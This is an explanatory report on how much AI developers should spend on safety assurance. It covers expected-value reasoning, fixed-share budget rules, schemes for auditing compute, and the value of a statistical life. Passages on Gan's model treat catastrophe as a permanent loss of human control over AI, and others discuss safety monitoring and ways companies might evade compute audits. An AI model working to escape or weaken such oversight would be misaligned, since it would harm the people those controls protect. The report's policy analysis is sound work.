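# How much should be spent assuring an AI system is safe

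## What safety assurance is and what it means to spend enough

Safety assurance is finding out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe, and mitigation is making it safer. Companies that build AI systems spend money, computing power and staff time on both. These activities compete with other uses of the same resources, so every developer ends up spending some amount on them, even if nobody chose it. Economists, safety engineers and health agencies have developed several ways to choose such an amount deliberately, mostly for roads, power stations, medicines and the like. Applying these methods to AI is harder, partly because the probabilities are much less certain.

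### Assurance and mitigation

Assurance is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", according to *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the final draft of the second edition of a vocabulary shared by the standards bodies ISO and IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. Assurance always concerns a particular claim, a statement that is either true or false. "This triage program is safe" is too vague to qualify. "In its first year, when nurses use it as intended, this triage program causes fewer than one death per million uses" is much closer, though a full claim would also state how much doubt about the figure is acceptable. The developer then gathers evidence from tests, inspections, simulations or audits, and writes an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers call the result an assurance case, or a safety case when the claim is about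 safety.

Governments use much the same idea. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *security assurance* applies the ISO wording to claims about security and privacy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance more loosely, as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems".

Mitigation acts on the risk itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and mitigation as choosing and putting in place "controls and countermeasures to reduce identified risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds a goal from older ISO and IEC texts, which is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Safety spending is the total spent on assurance and mitigation.

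The distinction matters for a budget. Suppose two companies have identical systems and $1 million each. One buys a filter that blocks dangerous outputs, which makes its users safer from the day it goes live, even if nobody measures the improvement. The other spends its million on a thorough test, reads the results, and releases the system just as it would have without the test, so its users face the same risk as before.

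Assurance affects people only if it can change a decision about whether to release, repair, restrict or withhold a system. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for companies with the most capable general-purpose models, ties risk assessment to these decisions. Companies that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only after judging its large-scale risks acceptable. If they are not, the company must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and then assess the risks again.

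The value of assurance also depends on how it affects other people's decisions. A hospital may buy a system because an auditor approved it, and an engineer who expects an audit may build more carefully. Poor assurance can therefore do damage, because a clean result from a weak test encourages people to rely on a dangerous system. Bengio and colleagues point out that a failure to find risks does not show that the risks are low, because flaws often escape testers who have limited access or resources.

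The literature does not always separate assurance from mitigation. ISO/IEC/IEEE count design, review and testing among the measures that reduce risk. Developers usually fix the problems that testing finds, but it is the fix that reduces the risk, and it has its own cost. A budget that combines the two therefore doesn't show how much was spent on each. Monitoring is harder to classify. Bengio and colleagues list it as mitigation, while the European Commission treats filtering a model's inputs and outputs as mitigation and gathering information about a model after release as part of risk analysis. That split seems right, because software that blocks a dangerous answer lowers the risk immediately, whereas a log that staff read at the end of the month helps only if they act on it.

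### What the money buys

Test runs are the most visible expense and often a small one. They cost more for AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands and using other software, than for systems that only answer questions. *EarlyEval* (2026) explains that every step calls the model at least once, and a single task can take dozens of steps. The fees can still be modest. Running seven agents through about 1,000 tasks each on *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, cost an estimated $1,500 in total. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through eight benchmarks, or standardised tests, cost a median of roughly $800, and 242 runs cost about $46,000. Some models cost far more to test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the cost of running one popular programming benchmark once on these models in the thousands of dollars.

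Sums like these strain a university group's budget but are very small next to a development budget of tens of millions. They also cover only the fees for running an existing test, not the staff needed to design a new one or interpret its results.

Qualified evaluators are scarce. The European Commission's chapter suggests that evaluators should have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have published an evaluation method, or have worked for three years in a directly relevant field. The UK government estimates that about 12,500 people work in the country's AI assurance sector, and assurance firms there report trouble finding staff with all the necessary skills, which can range from machine learning to law.

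Outside audits are a separate expense. Companies that follow the European chapter bring in independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Besides paying the auditor's fee, the client has to provide access to models, training data or internal records. According to the UK government, firms are often reluctant to do this because they worry about trade secrets or put commercial delivery first.

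Spending continues after release. Staff collect user feedback and incident reports, and some companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws. Under the European chapter, companies should also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to models already on the market.

Safety assurance also requires computing power, which developers call compute. The European Commission's chapter calls for enough of it to allow long test runs, parallel runs and repeats. A developer that uses compute for testing gives up whatever it would otherwise have done with the machines, such as training the next model or serving customers.

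Delay may be the largest cost, although nobody is billed for it. The same chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations of large-scale risks. If a system would produce $1 million of benefit a day until a competitor replaces it on a fixed date, four weeks of testing before release costs $28 million in lost benefit. If the delay instead moves all the benefits four weeks later, the loss is closer to four weeks' interest on them, a small fraction of $28 million. For a medical system, part of the loss falls on the patients it would have helped in the meantime.

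None of this determines how much assurance to buy. The European Commission and ISO/IEC/IEEE both make reasonable points about it, but neither gives a figure. The Commission's chapter calls for "adequate" staffing and for resources "appropriate" to the risk. ISO/IEC/IEEE observe that people demand stronger grounds for confidence the more they depend on a system.

### Expected value and the last dollar

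The usual way to get a figure starts from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A 1% chance of losing $500 million and a 99% chance of losing nothing give an expected loss of 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. Losses would average out to this amount over many such situations, although the loss in any one of them would be either $500 million or zero.

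Expected loss lets a buyer compare a certain cost today with an uncertain harm later. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.5% has an expected benefit of $2.5 million, so it is worth buying for $1 million but not for $4 million. This assumes that somebody can state the probability, and that the buyer regards a small chance of a huge loss as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size. A company that would go bankrupt after a $500 million loss might reasonably pay more.

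Most safety spending can go up or down by degrees, so it can follow what economists call the marginal rule, under which spending continues until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar of expected benefit. An additional dollar returns more than a dollar before that point and less than a dollar after it.

A simple curve shows the rule at work. Take an imaginary system with an expected harm of $160 million, and suppose that every $10 million of safety spending halves whatever harm remains. With spending *s* in millions of dollars, the remaining harm is:

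H(*s*) = 160 × 2^(−*s*/10)

The table follows the curve, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Expected harm left | Harm removed by the last 10 | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | – | 160 |
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 100.16 |

The first $10 million of spending removes $80 million of harm. The fourth $10 million breaks even, and the fifth removes less harm than it costs. The best stopping point is about $34.7 million, where an extra dollar of spending removes one dollar of harm. Spending and remaining harm then add up to about $49.1 million, the lowest possible total on this curve.

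That deliberately leaves about $14.4 million of expected harm in place. On this curve, no amount of spending brings the risk to zero, because each additional $10 million only halves the expected harm that remains. Some people will find this uncomfortable and feel that a developer should keep going until no risk is left. After $100 million of spending, about $160,000 of expected harm remains, and the last $10 million removed only about the same amount. That $10 million could probably have prevented much more harm if it had been spent on some other danger.

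In practice, the benefits of spending don't rise smoothly with each dollar. Half a test may change nobody's mind, so the first million dollars may achieve nothing and the second a great deal. A developer who applied the marginal rule mechanically would give up after the first dollar. In such cases it is sounder to compare whole options, including spending nothing. The marginal rule also applies within the safety budget. If another dollar of mitigation would do more good than another dollar of assurance, money should move from assurance to mitigation until an extra dollar would do equal good in either.

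### Best for the developer, best for society

The curve above includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. The spending level at its lowest point is the social optimum, the amount that is best for everyone taken together. The curve is lower for a developer that counts only its own costs, because it will never have to compensate some of the people harmed.

Suppose the developer bears a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. Its own expected loss then starts at $40 million instead of $160 million, and once it has spent about $14.7 million, each further dollar reduces that loss by less than a dollar. This private optimum is $20 million below the social optimum. It leaves about $57.7 million of expected harm, three quarters of which falls on other people. Spending and remaining harm total $72.4 million, about $23 million more than at the social optimum.

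A developer could instead be too cautious, because it collects only part of the good that its system does. A delay that seriously harms patients may do the company little harm. Either way, it matters who chooses how much to spend. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's own judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### An invented hospital system

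This report applies the different methods to the same invented example, in which a company develops an AI triage system for hospitals. When patients arrive at the emergency department, the system reads their symptoms and medical records and ranks the patients by how urgently they need a doctor. All the figures are fictitious and round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Quantity | Assumed figure |
|---|---|
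| Cost of development | $50 million |
| Number of uses | 10 million |
| Benefit before counting any harm | $300 million |
| Chance of a hidden defect | 10% |
| Deaths if the defect exists | 1 per 100,000 uses, so 100 |
| Value of each death | $10 million |

The $10 million stands for what people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one whole expected death.

The developer does not know whether the defect exists. If it does, it will cause 100 deaths, which at $10 million each is $1 billion of harm, more than three times the benefit. If it does not, the harm is zero. With a 10% chance that the defect exists, the expected harm is $100 million, or ten deaths, although the actual number would be either 100 or zero. These figures leave out the cost of a test, how reliably it would catch the defect, and the cost of a repair, all of which affect how much the developer should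 spend.

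## Rules that set a fixed share of the budget

The simplest way to decide how much to spend on safety is to fix a fraction in advance, such as a fifth of a developer's compute or a third of its research budget. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several such rules since 2023, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to follow one. The fractions all lie between a fifth and a third, but the rules differ much more in what the fraction applies to, and OpenAI's pledge failed partly over that question.

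### The proposals and their denominators

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It set aside 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" for this work, over four years. The pledge covered only a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' compute grows quickly. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of the starting amount is 10% of the total after one year, 5% after two, and just over 1% after four.

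The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, drew on interviews with about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One said that nobody ever told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last. All agreed that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more chips between reviews. The New Yorker later put the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a 2026 summary by the newsletter Tech Brew.

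OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. On the most generous reading of the pledge, nearly all the compute could arrive in the fourth year, so the company still had three years to deliver it when it disbanded the team.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2023), called on big technology companies and public funders to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. The paper came out in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety, as Insurance Journal reported at the time, and *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The proposed share applies only to research and development budgets, which exclude what a company spends on serving customers.

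They argue for spending more because they expect very large risks, estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, and doubt that training bigger models will solve the open problems. They describe a third as comparable to the funding for capability research. But these reasons would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it, suggested dividing up all of a company's compute. *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which the companies with the most capable models must use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The main purpose is to slow the development of more capable models while the companies keep earning revenue. The percentages are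 illustrative, and the group would eventually prefer a ceiling on the risk each company creates per month.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ptd (2026) tries to derive a number for the share. ptd wants companies to commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time their models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares the abilities of AI models on a single scale. The share would then rise as models improve.

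ptd derives the trigger of 205 by comparing the costs of two disasters. It takes the Chernobyl nuclear accident to have cost $700 billion and the most damaging AI attack so far, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, to have cost $3 billion to $6 billion. The accident was therefore between 117 and 233 times as costly, which is seven or eight doublings. ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, and admits that this is heavily simplified. The best public model at the time of the theft scored 169, and seven doublings add 35 points, which gives 204.

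The 25% figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The support for this range looks weak. ptd cites two documents, one of them a summary of answers from reactor vendors, and directs readers to the entry for a single vendor, Hitachi. Even a well-supported figure would be hard to apply to AI. The builder of a reactor works out what could go wrong, pays for the thick walls and spare pumps the design needs, and can then calculate safety's share of the cost. The result is what reactor safety happened to cost, which does not show that 25% was the right amount for a reactor, let alone for a company that trains AI models.

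| Proposal | Date | Safety share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by that date, over four years |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | October 2023 | At least one third | AI research and development budgets |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | 25%, after a start at about 5% | All of a company's compute |
| ptd | November 2026 | 25%, rising later | Compute, from a set level of capability |

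### Why people like shares

A fixed-share rule is simple to state. Nobody has to estimate the probability of a disaster or put a price on a life, so people can agree on a number however much they disagree about the danger. ptd defends the 25% share partly on these grounds. It is much less than ptd thinks the danger warrants, but companies might accept it, and a modest commitment now could make stricter ones easier to get later.

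Outsiders can also check compute more easily than most other things about an AI company. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems. Some regulations already use compute to decide which models they cover. A common justification, repeated in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), is that regulators can measure compute early in a model's development and outsiders can verify the figure. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware. A share rule is harder to verify than a chip count because somebody must also establish what the chips were doing.

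A fixed share also makes safety spending grow with the developer. A company whose compute doubles every six months also doubles its safety compute, without anyone having to renegotiate the share. If all its competitors have to set aside the same share, the company does not fall behind by being careful. If it set aside a quarter of its compute and its rivals did not, it would have less left than they did for training its next model.

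However, equal shares do not give equal protection. Suppose a good set of tests costs $2 million. Under a 20% rule, that would take the whole safety budget of a company with $10 million to spend. A company with $1 billion would have a safety budget of $200 million, a hundred times the cost of the tests, even if it had nothing else useful to buy.

A fixed share may be most useful as protection against short-term pressure. OpenAI's safety team had to compete for compute every quarter and kept losing. The 2023 pledge set a precise share, but it didn't clearly define the total that the share applied to or provide for an outside check. With those terms, the team would have had a firm commitment to insist on.

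### The hospital system under a share rule

The hypothetical hospital triage system cost $50 million to develop. On that budget, a 20% rule sets safety spending at $10 million, a 25% rule at $12.5 million, and a one-third rule at about $16.7 million. Most of the proposals concern compute, so applying them to money goes slightly beyond their scope. Any of these amounts could be sensible when the expected harm is $100 million.

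Now suppose the same system is used 100 million times instead of 10 million, with ten times as many patients. A hidden defect would kill 1,000 people instead of 100. The chance of a defect is still 10%, so the expected harm rises from $100 million to $1 billion. But development still costs $50 million, so the three rules still give assurance budgets of $10 million, $12.5 million and $16.7 million.

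This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million, however many hospitals use the system, and removes a tenth of the expected harm. In the original example it prevents $10 million of harm, so it isn't worth buying. With ten times as many patients it prevents $100 million of harm and is well worth buying. But a developer that treated any of the three shares as its whole safety budget could not afford it in either case.

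Making the safety budget proportional to the number of patients would not solve the problem, because neither the budget nor the number of patients shows how much harm the next dollar would prevent. On the imaginary curve in the previous section, where every $10 million halves the remaining harm, the best amount to spend was $34.7 million. If the initial harm is ten times as large, the best amount only roughly doubles, to about $67.9 million, because the extra $33 million halves the harm a little over three times, which cancels the tenfold increase.

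Share rules can also misdirect safety spending. If cheaper chips cut the development cost of the triage system to $25 million, all three amounts would fall by half, although the same patients would face the same possible defect. A 20% rule would also require $10 million of safety spending on a $50 million program that ordered the hospital's stationery.

Supporters of these rules could fairly reply that they mean them for the most advanced general-purpose models. More compute usually makes those models more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, so the budget is at least a rough guide to the danger. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also ask for "at least" a third, which makes their share a minimum. A minimum is less harmful than an exact share when the danger is unusually large, as long as companies spend more when they need to. It can still waste money when the danger is small.

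### What counts as safety spending

A developer can meet a share rule by doing more safety work or by classifying more of its existing work as safety. Relabelling is much cheaper, and a developer could often do it without lying.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs (Constantin, 2026). If this overhead applied to everything the company ran, monitoring would take 20 of every 120 units of compute, or about 17% of the total. If monitoring counted towards a 20% rule, OpenAI would then come close to meeting it without doing any safety research. Monitoring can reduce risk, so it seems odd to exclude it. But Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted the money to go to unsolved research problems, and a developer could spend heavily on monitoring without solving any of them.

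A fixed share is harder to apply to research that serves both safety and capability. A model that reliably follows instructions is less likely to do something harmful, and it is also a better product. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues' list of research areas includes robustness, meaning that a system behaves predictably in new situations, which paying customers also want. OpenAI planned to use its 20% to build an AI system that could do safety research about as well as a human researcher. Such a system could probably do capability research too.

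The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects will probably be a mixture. It proposes instead to require companies to publish the results and code from their safety compute, with a few exceptions, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. Auditors would check that a company had published this material, and wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment was about safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and then give the findings to its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat.

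The group acknowledges that companies will not want to use their best code and methods in experiments they have to publish, so people may learn less from the research about the most advanced models. The group would therefore let researchers ask auditors for permission to keep more details secret. It would also start with a share of about 5%, low enough that regulators could tolerate all of it going to capability research, and raise it to 25% only if the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

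Compulsory publication seems to remove most of the motive for relabelling, but it doesn't ensure that the research is good. A company could fill its quota with huge, dull experiments and publish every one. Capability would also still advance, because all companies could use any published capability findings. The AI Futures Project assumes in its calculations that the 25% for safety would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute for capability research. Since the rule leaves only 5% for capability research, that would double the effective amount.

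### Auditing the use of compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of compute that goes to capability research and let companies use the rest for customers, safety research and monitoring. They explain in some detail how a company could measure these shares and how an outsider could check them.

The company would start by logging every job that runs on its chips, including the hours used, chip type, time and user. For research jobs, it would also record the code, the data and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For customer use, it would record whether the model's answers later went into training, since a company could otherwise use outside customers as a cover for producing training data.

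Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, because a new chip can do much more work in an hour than an old one. Without this step, the company could give its safety researchers a fifth of its chips and keep all the new ones for other teams.

AI classifiers and human staff would then sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen count any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. A company could exclude an experiment from that category only by showing that the experiment did very little to advance capability. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of the boundary and that many cases are borderline.

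The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies an independent auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as having little effect on capability. These would be chosen at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen, so a company that hid a big capability project under another label would risk having to describe it publicly. The auditor would verify the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures first in the safety frameworks they file under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, and later in financial disclosures or under some other rule with serious penalties for false statements.

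Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor has to check both that the visible compute is doing what the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. The second check is needed because even perfect records from one data centre would not reveal forbidden work in another.

In a post about the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of how the shares of compute might change. Capability research falls from 64% to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Misuse classifiers and research with little effect on capability each rise from 4% to 11%. They estimate that a 15% limit on capability work starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent a catastrophe,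 and they say they are not very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

Executives might deceive the auditor, staff might run a secret project without the executives' knowledge, and researchers under pressure might classify ambiguous jobs in the company's favor. Dean and Larsen think the basic method is too weak to withstand this, but they argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to evade it. If that means 6% of all compute, the audit would be precise enough to show that capability research had fallen from 64% to 19%. It would be much less useful for enforcing a small safety share. In their example, research with little effect on capability initially gets only 4% of compute, which is less than the error.

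### Who should give up the compute

Spending a larger share of the budget on safety leaves less for other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model of a single AI company to study whether compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research, and when the company should use it.

The company starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. The model begins when AI can do all the company's programming. If the shares stay the same, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Gan calls these 18 months the takeoff period. In the model, a catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Total compute doubles every six months, so safety research gets more compute even if its share stays at 5%.

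Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*, which reduces the danger at every later date. The formula for the danger in any month is:

hazard = (danger from operating + danger from advancing) × e^(−*S*)

The danger from operating builds up each month the company runs a model of a given capability, because the model gets more chances to do something disastrous. The danger from advancing comes with each step up in capability, whether the company takes it quickly or slowly. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves both dangers from then on, which takes roughly eight months of safety research at the starting 5% share.

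More compute speeds up learning, but with diminishing returns. If *s* is the safety share in per cent, and the speed of learning at a 5% share is 1, then:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(*s*/5)

Half of the original learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore makes learning only about a fifth faster.

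Gan then adds up the hazard over the takeoff period to get a total, *H*, and calculates the probability of catastrophe as 1 − e^(−*H*). With the starting shares, *H* is about 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

An imaginary regulator tries to lower this probability within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might overtake the company. The table shows the results when all the extra safety compute comes from customers and capability research keeps its 50%.

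| Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability gain, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at the start, falling in stages to 5% by halfway | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same 11.5% under all three of the higher safety budgets. Spending early works better because knowledge from the first months reduces the danger in all later months. Customers also lose less when the company diverts a given share at the start, because it has less compute and weaker models then. If the initial probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the best customer-funded schedule lowers it to about 14%.

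Taking compute from capability research instead of from customers slows the arrival of more capable models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. It also keeps the company operating at each level for longer. On balance, at the constant 14.8% safety share in Gan's main example, a unit of safety compute removes 25% more hazard if it comes from capability research than from customers. But customers also wait longer for better models.

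Moving one percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays the end of the takeoff period by only 0.11 months, or about three days. How much customers lose from that delay depends on how much of the capability research compute they can use once the period ends and the company no longer needs it. If they can use all of it, their share rises from 45% to 95%. Each day of delay is then a large loss, and they lose less if the safety compute comes from their current share. If they can't use any of it, their share stays at 45%, they lose much less by waiting, and capability research should supply at least some of the safety compute.

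In Gan's main example, if customers will get more than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period, taking extra safety compute from them sacrifices less than taking it from capability research. Below 63.5%, the reverse is true. This threshold rises as the regulator lets customers lose more, because customers miss each unit of compute more when they have less left. Once the regulator is willing to let them lose about 30% of their services, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less even if customers will get all the compute later.

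These percentages follow from assumed judgements and are not estimates of the actual risk. Gan takes the 75%, the 18 months and the 12-month limit from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which gave its numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also chooses the strength of safety research to fit that example. The starting shares and the way the model values services are assumptions too, although Gan compares the starting shares with what one company has reported. If the value of extra services diminishes more sharply, the dividing line rises from 63.5% to about 240%. Because a customer share can't exceed 100%, capability research would then be the cheaper source in every case. The same is true if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, a level at least one large developer may already exceed.

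Gan also tests whether a regulator can safely fix the shares before knowing how well safety research works. The test covers 13 possibilities, including some where safety research is weak or its findings don't carry over well to stronger models, and three where safety research also advances capability. The regulator has to choose one constant set of shares for all 13, and Gan compares the result with the best constant shares for someone who knew in advance which possibility was true.

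In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, the regulator's ignorance raises the probability of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points compared with full knowledge. If safety research does advance capability, the gap can reach 5.9 points, because a given safety share then causes less delay and customers lose less, so a regulator who knew this could have required a larger share. Uncertainty about which work counts as safety therefore matters even when the company is honest. The model assumes that the regulator can see how the company uses its compute and can enforce the rule. Dean and Larsen are trying to make both possible.

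This result is weaker support for a constant share than it first appears, because it compares one constant share with another and leaves out what the regulator could gain by changing the share over time. In the table above, the best schedule beats the constant 14.8% by nearly seven percentage points at the same cost to customers.

Supporters of share rules disagree about whether the share should rise or fall over time. ptd wants it to rise as models become more capable, and the AI Futures Project would raise it from 5% to 25%, though mainly to test the rules before relying on them. In Gan's model, the safety share should start high and fall. The AI Futures Project also argues that a constant limit on capability research gains most of its extra time too early, when the risk is lower and AI systems can't yet help much with safety research. Gan's conclusion assumes that early findings stay useful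 for later models and that safety research doesn't become too much more productive as AI improves. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would rise only if that productivity more than tripled over the takeoff period. Nobody knows whether it will, but AI systems that can do the work of top experts might well increase it that much.

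## The value of a statistical life

The $10 million value per death in the hospital example has so far been an assumption. Economists call such a figure the value of a statistical life, and they base it on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Unlike a fixed share of the budget, a developer's spending limit based on this figure rises with the number of people in danger.

### The arithmetic

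The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the figure to compare the health benefits of pollution rules with their costs. In the worked example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page of answers to common questions, 100,000 people consider a cut of 1 in 100,000 in their risk of dying over the next year. On average they would pay $100 each for it. Together they would pay $10 million, and the group could expect one fewer death that year. The general formula is:

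value of a statistical life = payment per person ÷ cut in each person's risk

Here that is $100 ÷ 0.00001, or $10 million.

The $10 million figure reflects what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not the price of any particular person. Each member of the group gives up only $100 for slightly better odds, and none of them knows whose death the money would prevent. Rescuers may spend far more than $10 million to save a named miner trapped underground, and few people would object.

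The figure also holds only for small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk would not necessarily pay $5 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk, if only because most people do not have $5 million. EPA notes that its rules typically cut a person's risk by at most 1 in 1,000 a year. Applying the value to human extinction therefore requires a separate argument.

The EPA thinks the term "value of a statistical life" is misleading and has proposed "value of mortality risk" instead, stated in dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. A value of $10 million per statistical life then becomes $10 per person, which sounds much less like the price of someone's life.

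### Wages, purchases and surveys

Most estimates come from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one kills an extra 1 worker in 10,000 each year and pays $1,000 a year more. Workers who take it accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $10 million per statistical life. Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare large numbers of workers and try to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of skill, location and other factors. They can make similar estimates from purchases such as safer cars, bicycle helmets and smoke detectors.

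The main weakness of wage studies is that researchers often measure the risk badly. They may know the death rate for a whole industry but not for a particular job, and workers may not know it either. People who choose dangerous work may also mind danger less than others do.

Surveys avoid some of these problems because researchers can describe exactly the risk they want to value and can question anyone, including children's parents and retired people. But respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state. They also find it hard to say how much more they would give for a risk reduction of 2 in 100,000 than for one of 1 in 100,000, since both feel like almost nothing.

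Estimates vary widely. EPA's *Appendix B* (2024), part of the agency's guidelines for economic analysis, lists the 26 estimates EPA used to calculate its own figure. The 21 wage estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million in 2022 dollars, and the five survey estimates range from $2.69 million to $8.51 million. EPA fits a curve to all 26 and uses the curve's average, $10.7 million, which is higher than any of the survey estimates. The standard deviation, which measures how far estimates typically lie from the average, is $7.2 million.

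These studies are also old. They appeared between 1974 and 1991, and EPA acknowledges that incomes and attitudes to risk may have changed since. EPA has adjusted its value for inflation and income but has not updated it with new research since 1997, according to Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point to newer evidence from a 2025 review by the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) of 277 studies from 49 countries. They consider the remaining uncertainty acceptable for public policy. That seems fair if analysts show a range, but a single figure of $10.7 million looks far more exact than the studies behind it allow.

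### Official figures

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department updates the figure annually for changes in prices and real incomes.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, uses a much lower figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 for a fatal injury in 2024/25, in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest covers items such as lost output, medical care and administration. The total is roughly $3 million, so the American figure is between four and five times as high. British incomes are lower than American ones, but not by nearly that much, so most of the gap probably comes from the methods the two governments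 use.

Agencies also have to decide whether the value should depend on age. In April 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates toys and household goods, issued guidance that doubled the value for people under 18, to about $26 million. Analysts were to use the higher value to test how much it changed their results. In February 2026 the commission withdrew the guidance and returned to one value for all ages.

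The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives several reasons. Other federal agencies use a single value for children and adults. The evidence for doubling it for children came from only four surveys, of groups such as parents in Milan and Orlando, which asked about illnesses such as cancer that have little to do with faulty products. Some of the differences between children and adults were not statistically significant. The guidance would also have halved the value of a person's safety on their eighteenth birthday. The commission feared that courts would strike down rules that relied on the guidance, and that people would suspect the agency of inflating benefits to justify rules it already wanted.

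This evidence does not show that people value children's and adults' safety equally, but an agency that cannot say how large the difference is will find it easier to defend a single value for both.

The opposite adjustment would give less weight to older people. One method divides the value of a statistical life by the number of years a person can expect to live. If $10 million stands for 40 remaining years, each year is worth $250,000, and the death of someone with ten years left counts as $2.5 million. This method would matter a lot for a hospital triage system, because many emergency patients are old. EPA does not recommend it, because it assumes that every year of life has the same value and the evidence on age is mixed. In some studies, the amount people will pay to reduce their risk of death peaks in middle age, while in others it stays level or rises with age.

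### EPA's change on air pollution

EPA has kept its value of a statistical life but has stopped applying it to fine particles and ozone, two of the most important air pollutants. In an analysis of new limits for gas-burning turbines, EPA (2026) said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing either pollutant. It will still estimate emissions, and it may return to dollar values once it is confident enough in the modelling. The change applies to all proposals from EPA's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

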